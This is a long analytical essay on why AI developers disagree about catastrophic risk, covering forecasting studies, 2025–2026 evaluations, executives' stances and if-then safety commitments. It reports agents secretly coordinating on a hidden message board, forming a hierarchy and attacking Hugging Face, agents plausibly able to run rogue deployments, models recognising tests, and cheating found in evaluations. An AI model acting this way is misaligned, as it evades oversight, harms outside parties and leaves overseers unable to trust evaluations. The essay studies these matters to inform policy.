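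Even this crux would narrow the disagreement only slightly. The pair in the middle of the ranking is a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If the evaluators found these abilities, the two estimates would rise to 0.22% and 30.5%, and the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If they found nothing by the deadline, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. When each answer is weighted by how likely the pair thought it was, the gap shrinks by about one point on average. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the expected reduction is 5.35% of the disagreement. Most of that convergence would come from concerned participants becoming less worried after years without bad news.

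The next table gives the median forecasts for six of the questions. Before participants considered any of these questions, the median forecast was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (sceptics / concerned) | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1.0% | 25% |
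| AI causes two disasters, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 0.25% / 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% / 2% | 1.0% | 20% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.10% | 2% |

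These figures are rough. The concerned participants' median estimate was 37% when they first considered the two disasters for about ten minutes, and 17% when they spent about an hour on the same question.

No single event on the full list would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate above 1.3%, which is still deadlock in the simple model. Four of the events would each lower the median concerned participant's estimate below 10%, which is out of the assurance game. Reassuring evidence could therefore end the concerned side's restraint more easily than alarming evidence could persuade the sceptics to show any. Several alarming events together might do more, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations.

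The sceptics' low estimates don't necessarily mean that they would race. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Someone who thinks extinction is 99 times as bad as winning is good would hold back once the risk passed 1%, and the median sceptic's estimate would pass that threshold after the two disasters. Evidence that seems too weak to matter can therefore be enough to restrain a developer that gives extinction this much weight.

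Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was about its own peers. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters raised their estimates to 5% or more, and the concerned group would learn most if alignment researchers halved theirs. The sceptics wouldn't change their own estimates in response to the alignment researchers, so that question had the most negative value of discrimination on the list. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of surprising new information. That is sensible, but it means the same news would affect people differently depending on who accepted it first.

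### How much would the answers settle?

Some of the questions could be answered without changing anyone's view of the danger. One was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a problem on David Hilbert's list that was still open in 2023, or a Millennium Prize problem. Under the rules, a panel of experts decides.

The sceptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, but both groups' forecasts implied that a yes would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. Questions on several other familiar topics, including faster economic growth and a US law requiring tests before deployment, had no value of information for the median member of either group.

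Most of the questions stay open until 2030, unless the event happens sooner. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the questions about AI seeking power or evading control, but the wording is loose enough that people could disagree about whether they count. One sceptic thought the abilities in the METR question might appear in a "Yes, but only barely" form. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one version of evading shutdown would take a team of human engineers and was much harder than the other criteria.

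This problem may have gone unnoticed in the forecasts. If asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the criteria. They would then give different likelihood ratios for the same description, even if they would react the same way to the same event. Developers would get more use from a crux if they first agreed on examples of what would and wouldn't count.

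### Are the better forecasters right about the risk?

The adversarial collaboration followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. If two sides can't persuade each other, they might defer to whichever has predicted better so far.

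Karger and his co-authors find this puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come with much stronger systems.

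One reader of the institute's summary argued that an argument that fails to persuade people with a good predictive record is probably weak. The reader added that the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%, while AI safety researchers may want to believe that their work could save the world. This would be a strong point if the superforecasters' record extended to AI.

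So far, sharing evidence doesn't seem to make developers agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

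The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI are weak evidence, because four benchmarks that all rose in the same period are closer to one observation than to four. Predicting the speed of progress correctly also doesn't make someone right about its danger. Across the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. Developers therefore can't yet settle their disagreement by comparing forecasting records.

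Developers could gain some accuracy by combining their estimates. In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though there was no sign that it was more accurate than simply extending current trends. But a developer would have to accept a median that contradicted its own estimate, and the tournament doesn't show that medians are accurate about events as remote and unprecedented as an AI catastrophe.

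### Whose views change after a debate?

Arguments about AI risk change the minds of people who haven't heard many of them before. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a roughly hour-long event at Harvard University. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. He gave a short talk, responded to Kestin's questions and counterarguments, and took questions from the audience.

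The survey asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went on largely unimpeded. This is closer to the p in the race models than an overall forecast is, because it leaves out the chance that somebody intervenes. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose by one answer range, from about 50% to about 70%. The ranges were wide, so this overstates the change. The mean rose by only six points, to 57%, and 54 people didn't change their answer.

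People who already knew more about the subject were less likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who knew a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who knew a great deal, seven raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

The study has no comparison group, and it measured opinions right after a persuasive talk by one of its authors, so some of the effect may have been politeness or may have faded within a week. The audience was also not sceptical to begin with, as the median person already thought catastrophe about as likely as not. But the pattern fits the adversarial collaboration, in which people who knew the arguments well hardly changed their views in eight weeks. AI executives have heard these arguments for years, so a public debate is more likely to persuade a new board member or an investor than a chief executive.

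### From forecasters to executives

None of these studies tested people who run AI companies, and executives should be harder to persuade in at least one respect. Participants in the adversarial collaboration were paid by the hour, had moderators, stayed anonymous in its report and had no product to defend. A chief executive who publicly raised their estimate of catastrophic risk from 1% to 15% would have to explain to investors and staff why the company was still racing to develop AI.

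On the other hand, a sceptical executive may need much less persuading than a sceptical forecaster. The institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 to reach the 10% threshold, while someone who starts at 3% needs a ratio of 3.6, and someone at 5% needs only 2.1. Altman's "very low" could mean any of these probabilities. A single good evaluation might therefore be enough to change one sceptical company's conduct but far too weak to change another's.

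Frontier developers also have more evidence to share than the 2023 participants did, because they have unreleased models and internal test results that their rivals have never seen. The participants worked mostly from public material, so their disagreement must have come largely from different priors or different readings of the same evidence. Pooling the developers' private evidence could remove the part of their disagreement that comes from it, but nobody outside the companies knows how large that part is.

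Sharing all the evidence would resolve only some of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the differences between AI's optimists and pessimists into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Shared test results can correct a factual premise, and sometimes a causal one. But Zuckerberg and Amodei could accept the same results and still disagree about how bad it would be for one company to control superintelligence.

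It also matters who produces the evidence. The forecasters would have learned most from their own peers. If executives are similar, a sceptical company will take an alarming result more seriously from its own engineers than from a worried rival. Developers that want to persuade each other should therefore let the sceptic help design the test and run it on its own model.

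## Did the evaluations and incidents of 2025 and 2026 bring developers closer?

Frontier developers gained much shared evidence in 2025 and 2026. Two companies tested each other's models, four let outsiders examine unreleased models, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. By December 2026, the leaders who had already taken the risk seriously had moved towards restraint, but the declared sceptics mostly hadn't.

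### What did they all see?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy because they were unsure. The exercise showed that rivals can test each other's models without a treaty, but it gave them little reason to change their estimates of catastrophic risk, because a developer that put the risk at 1% and one that put it at 20% would both have expected flaws of this kind.

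In February, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which offered governments and companies a common account of the evidence. The experts still disagreed about how likely a loss of control is. They also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use.

That spring, the evaluator METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

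Something close to that happened at OpenAI in the summer. The company had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them made contact through a secret message board. They shared over 70,000 messages and files there and set up a hierarchy. The agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with more resources when its computing budget ran low. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

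On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

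The last major piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

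An acceleration figure, which doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe, matters much more to someone who thinks safety work needs time than to someone who thinks companies will fix each problem as it appears.

Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

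The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had crossed it. She works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

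### From July to December

Employees acted before their leaders did. On 28 July, four weeks before the detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 people at AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them could presumably see that AI was speeding up their own work.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. He told the BBC that without a slowdown "there is a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* (not the employees' statement of the same name).

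In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a more capable swarm might behave. Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed his call the same day. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right". Altman called Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators inside each company a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would adopt it, as Huamani and Chan reported.

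Three days after the endorsements, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been holding private talks about safety for weeks and had begun to discuss a permanent industry body, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *刚刚，OpenAI与Anthropic CEO罕见同台，黄仁勋当场唱反调* (2026). These talks make the endorsements look less sudden.

Opposition came just as quickly. On 15 September, Huang told a conference in San Francisco that a company with an unsafe product should hold it back, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. The same day, Zuckerberg argued that market incentives are enough. He added that Meta was devoting a significant majority of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement (Quiroz-Gutierrez,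 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If so, Meta was already holding back from part of the race that worried Amodei, while rejecting an agreement to do so.

Altman and Amodei disagreed at the same conference about how to slow down. Huxiu reported that Altman was disappointed that some companies seemed to promise responsible behaviour only if their rivals behaved responsibly too, and that he thought this was dangerous. But a worried developer in an assurance game would make the same conditional promise, while Altman's standard suits a developer that would hold back whatever its rivals did.

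China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The ministry was responding to Amodei's essay, which had described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger" to the world, so its answer is weak evidence of how dangerous Chinese officials think AI is. They were evidently still willing to discuss accidents. Later that month, around a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

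By the end of November, Amodei had delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and was calling for legal limits on speed. Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang appears to have come to support a coordinated slowdown, although Meta signed the White House accord in September and its chief AI officer warned about superintelligence in November.

### A new estimate or a new policy?

None of the four leaders who endorsed the slowdown published a higher estimate of the risk. The table compares what the heads of five American developers said before September with what they said from then on.

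| Leader | Stated estimate of the risk | Earlier position | Position from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% in 2025, no new figure | Would pause if every rival did (January 2026) | Wants to slow down, opposes a halt |
| Altman | "Very low" in July 2026, "non-zero" in October | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Backs a slowdown and outside evaluators |
| Hassabis | Above zero, no figure | Would advocate a pause if every rival paused (January 2026) | Backs a slowdown |
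| Musk | About 20%, no new figure | Would pause if he could, but thought it unrealistic (2023) | Backs a slowdown |
| Zuckerberg | None | Did not sign the 2023 statement | Opposes a coordinated slowdown |

The events of 2026 seem to have made Amodei, Hassabis and Musk more willing to press for restraint in public, which is useful. But all three had already said they would welcome some form of it if it were possible.

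Altman's position on policy changed the most, with no visible change in his estimate of the risk of extinction. On 30 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, he still called the odds of extinction "very low". *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that by mid-September he had called the attack a "wake-up call", endorsed a slowdown, and asked for US regulation and an agreement between the US and China. He may have privately raised his estimate from, say, 1% to 4%, or he may have kept it the same and become more worried about damage short of extinction, such as cyberattacks.

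Amodei says he changed his mind partly because a slowdown could now achieve more. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

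This argument can change a developer's choice even if its risk estimate, p, stays the same. In the simple model, joint restraint is worth 0 because nobody builds anything. Suppose instead that both developers use the time to cut the risk to a tenth, then build the system together at the safer pace, each with an equal chance of winning. For a developer that puts the original risk at 9%, joint restraint is then worth about 0.17 and racing alone 0.10. That developer would have raced before, but would now hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. A developer at 5% would still race, because racing alone is worth 0.50 to it and joint restraint only about 0.20. Even a good case for using the time well therefore mostly persuades developers that were already close to the threshold.

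The evaluators changed their estimates most clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up that year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Inside information changed their minds about something measurable. Mowshowitz himself hardly changed his view, because he had already taken the companies' public warnings at face value. But all of them were already worried about AI, and the figure they revised was the speed of progress, so the episode doesn't show that the same data would make a sceptic expect a catastrophe.

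Worried people who accept the same evidence also disagree about what to do. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small", and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making them that small would take many years of slower development, more than the American lead over China allows. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. His group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. It estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

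### Did the leaders have other reasons?

Commercial interest explains the September positions almost as well as belief does, and most of the leaders might have taken the same sides without any beliefs about catastrophe. A slowdown preserves the order of the companies, which would favor Anthropic because it was ahead. Karpf notes that it had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was outcompeting OpenAI. Meta was behind, and a slowdown would make it harder to catch up. Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips.

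Musk is the main exception. His company xAI was behind the leaders, so a slowdown would presumably have hurt it, but he has been warning about AI for more than a decade. His endorsement is easier to explain by his beliefs than by his commercial interests. Still, posting it required no sacrifice, so it doesn't prove much.

Amodei also made a commercial argument for slowing down. He told the September conference that businesses were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the possible value from existing models. If he is right, AI companies could keep growing for years on the technology they already have, as long as no rival raced ahead with something better. A slowdown would then cost the leading companies little if they all took part, which makes their support for it more believable but less of a sacrifice.

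Anthropic's share offering could have influenced its behaviour in either direction, because a warning that advertises the product can also alarm investors. METR's findings, which appeared two weeks before the shares went on sale, embarrassed the company by showing that its public report had been too cautious, but they also showed investors that its models were improving twice as fast as before. OpenAI's decision to postpone its own offering while it worked on safety is better evidence, because delay can be expensive, but a company recovering from a public failure might have postponed its offering anyway.

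Lawsuits are a weaker explanation. Florida sued OpenAI in June and other states followed in October, but these cases were mostly about harm to ChatGPT users. California didn't sue over the Hugging Face attack until 16 November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. OpenAI may have expected that suit in September and wanted to appear responsible. But its lawyers would have had reason to stop Altman from calling the attack a wake-up call, since a plaintiff could quote him. Fear of lawsuits against OpenAI also doesn't explain why Hassabis and Musk endorsed the same proposal.

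Companies that expect regulation often try to shape it. But strict federal rules can't have looked imminent in September, when President Trump was rejecting a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins". The explanation fits November better, when Congress was considering bills and Amodei published his own principles for legislation, though by then he had been asking for regulation for years.

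Most of these motives can coexist with genuine worry, and the public statements can't separate them.

### Why did the evaluations settle so little?

An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous more easily than it can show that it is safe. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs. A test of 300 runs would miss it 97% of the time, but a company running 50,000 of these agents would almost certainly encounter it. Testers also have to look for the right thing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, and no test of a single agent could have revealed how 1,200 of them would organise.

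A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A developer that saw a 20% chance that a model was dangerous would lower its estimate to about 5% if the model passed. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and always passes when it does, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 14%, which is still above the 10% threshold for restraint. A failure would still raise the estimate to 50%. Worried developers therefore have good reason to stay worried when a model passes.

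Evaluators can look for this kind of deception, but they need the company's help. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a checklist of questions that OpenAI answered to make METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A rival that didn't trust OpenAI's answers would have less reason to trust METR's findings.

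Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Evaluation results may therefore be least precise when developers most need them.

Companies also control what others learn. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had shared private material for that review, and outsiders could read the unfavourable verdict. The terms of such reviews vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

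| Investigation | What the evaluators could see | What the company could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 (Wijk and colleagues) | Six days of work at OpenAI | OpenAI made some redactions, but none that mattered to the conclusions beyond those the investigators noted |
| Misalignment, October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
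| Research acceleration, November 2026 (METR) | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic said that it made the November redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, because the best evidence that AI is accelerating research may also show a rival how to accelerate its own research. Even a worried company that wants to convince a sceptic therefore has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to withhold its most convincing evidence, and the sceptic has to rely on METR's assessment instead.

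Even full access wouldn't guarantee agreement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The two groups largely shared the same worries and had seen much of the same data.

Sceptics mainly question what a failure shows. Amodei and Huang both treated AI safety as an engineering problem, but they disagreed about what other companies should do when one company has a safety problem. Amodei compared AI developers to carmakers and said that when a competitor's brakes fail, a responsible company checks its own brakes instead of attacking the competitor. According to Huxiu, Huang thinks a company that is unsure of its system should fix it while everyone else keeps going, and that existing product liability law is enough. LeCun's complaint about badly designed sandboxes fits Huang's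 view.

The Hugging Face attack hardly affects estimates of the risk from other developers if failures come from careless work at one company, in this case OpenAI, but it is a warning to every developer if they come from the way all such models learn. METR's spring finding supports the second explanation because it covered four companies, including Meta. But a sceptic can answer that "plausibly had the ability and motive" is a tentative finding, and that the attack killed nobody and did little economic damage. Someone who believes that engineers learn from small failures would expect incidents like this one before the technology became safe.

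### The case for evaluators who stay

Amodei proposes to address some of these problems by giving outside evaluators permanent access. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

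A permanent evaluation team can watch models doing ordinary work, which the models are less likely to mistake for a test. It can also see internal models that the public can't. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when internal models are included.

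The August report is perhaps the best argument for this arrangement. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant an estimate just under two, with a real possibility that it was higher. METR could compare the public and private versions and tell readers when the company had removed something important, so they at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

Long access would also help rivals monitor each other. An evaluator working in several companies could confirm that each one is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how any of them trains its systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this kind of early warning makes restraint easier to sustain, whether or not the companies agree about p.

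There are few evaluators, though. The eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, but it still depended on the company for access. Evaluators who publish damaging findings may worry that they won't be invited back. A legal right to enter and to publish would reduce that pressure, and Amodei wants governments to require access at the other frontier companies.

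Sceptics may also doubt that the evaluators are neutral, since many people who choose this work are worried about AI. A company such as Meta might trust a team more if it included engineers the company had nominated. Meta let METR test its internal models months before Zuckerberg spoke out against a coordinated slowdown, so a developer can evidently accept inspection without sharing Amodei's view of the danger.

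## What can developers agree on while they still disagree about the risk?

In September 2026 Amodei, who has put the risk at 25%, signed the same White House safety accord as Huang, who sees a 0% chance that 2030 will be the end of the world. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the accord asks frontier developers for internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Both camps could find their own position in the accord. It makes each company responsible for its own technology, as Zuckerberg had wanted, and Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The signatories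 had already taken several of the steps, so signing required little of them.

Negotiators who disagree about how likely a future event is can sign a contingent contract, in which what each side owes depends on whether the event happens. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie recommended such contracts to managers in a 1999 article, *Betting on the Future*, because the parties don't have to settle whose forecast is right.

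Developers who disagree about the risk can still agree to a pause that takes effect only if a certain test result appears. Suppose a sceptical developer would lose 10 by pausing, and its worried rival would gain 20 from that pause if the result appears and nothing otherwise. The sceptic gives the result a 5% chance and the rival gives it 50%. The rival therefore values an unconditional pause at 10, which only matches the sceptic's loss and leaves nothing to bargain over. If the sceptic has to pause only when the result appears, it expects to lose 0.5, while the promise is still worth 10 to the rival. The rival could offer any concession that loses it less than 10 and is worth more than 0.5 to the sceptic.

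Disagreement makes this deal easier. If both developers gave the result a 5% chance, the promise would be worth 1 to the developer receiving it and an expected loss of 0.5 to the one making it, for a combined gain of 0.5. If both gave it 50%, the combined gain would be 5. When the developer receiving the promise gives it 50% and the one making it gives it 5%, the combined gain is 9.5. Some of that gain is imaginary, as in any bet, because the two can't both be right about the probability. But some of it is real, because if the result does appear, one developer gains 20 from the pause and the other loses 10.

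The arrangement fails with a sceptic who expects the result and thinks it harmless. A developer that gives the result a 90% chance faces an expected cost of 9, and its low p doesn't reduce that. The expected cost depends heavily on the chosen event, as forecasts from the 2023 adversarial collaboration show. The median sceptic saw a 1% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown by 2030, so a pause tied to that finding would have an expected cost of 0.1. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem, so a pause tied to that would have an expected cost of 2, even though the event would hardly worry either group.

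A sceptic may lose little by promising to hold back if a given result appears, but it loses the full 10 if the result does appear and it keeps the promise. In the simple model, a developer that starts with a 1% estimate of the risk needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 before it would hold back voluntarily, so if the trigger is weaker, it will want to break its promise. The parties must then either choose a trigger strong enough to change the sceptic's mind, which may come late, or have somebody enforce the promise.

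### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, applied this idea to AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. He argued that this could appeal to people who expect X soon, because they would expect important safeguards before long, and also to people who expect X late or never, because they would expect to pay for little beyond testing.

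His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The novice he imagines has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses what he calls a tripwire if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. The developer could then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from it, and could store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it.

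Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices build and release a weapon, because the experiment would require asking them to do it. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes or, more often, exam-style questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may be dangerous or may have memorised similar questions. The tests therefore can't settle a disagreement between a sceptic and a worried developer once a model passes, which is when they most need an answer. Karnofsky partly addresses this with a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

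Holden Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought regulation would have to follow. His follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), describes six candidate triggers. He now works on Anthropic's safety policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

### Five frameworks

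The five main American developers have all published documents of roughly this kind. The table gives examples of the events that trigger a duty and who decides that they have happened. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI's decision procedure come from the versions published in 2025.

| Company | Examples of triggers | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | An internal advisory group recommends, management decides, a board committee oversees |
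| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage, automated AI research | The company, with some outside review |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Internal councils |
| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Senior managers |
| xAI | A model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions, or lies in half or more of the cases in an honesty test | The company's own staff |

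xAI's triggers are the easiest for a rival to check, since anyone with the tests and the model can repeat them. They are also lax, because a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. The others describe abilities that matter more but leave more to judgment, and in every case the judge works for the company or reports to it. Anthropic has gone furthest to loosen that tie. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that also elects some of the company's directors, has had the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers, according to the update log that Anthropic keeps.

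The people who judge risk inside a company can also change. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders could not easily tell who was right.

### When rivals don't match the promise

Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause letting a developer stop complying if someone who wasn't complying was close to building a more capable model. Several companies have adopted something similar. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must announce the change and stay more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted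 similar ones. Meta's word "uniquely" has much the same effect, because Meta's model is no longer the only one that enables an attack if a rival's model also does.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping a set level of protection on models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, from what it only recommends to the whole industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Some of those recommendations had been unilateral promises in the previous version. *Time* reported that the company would now delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The version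 in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

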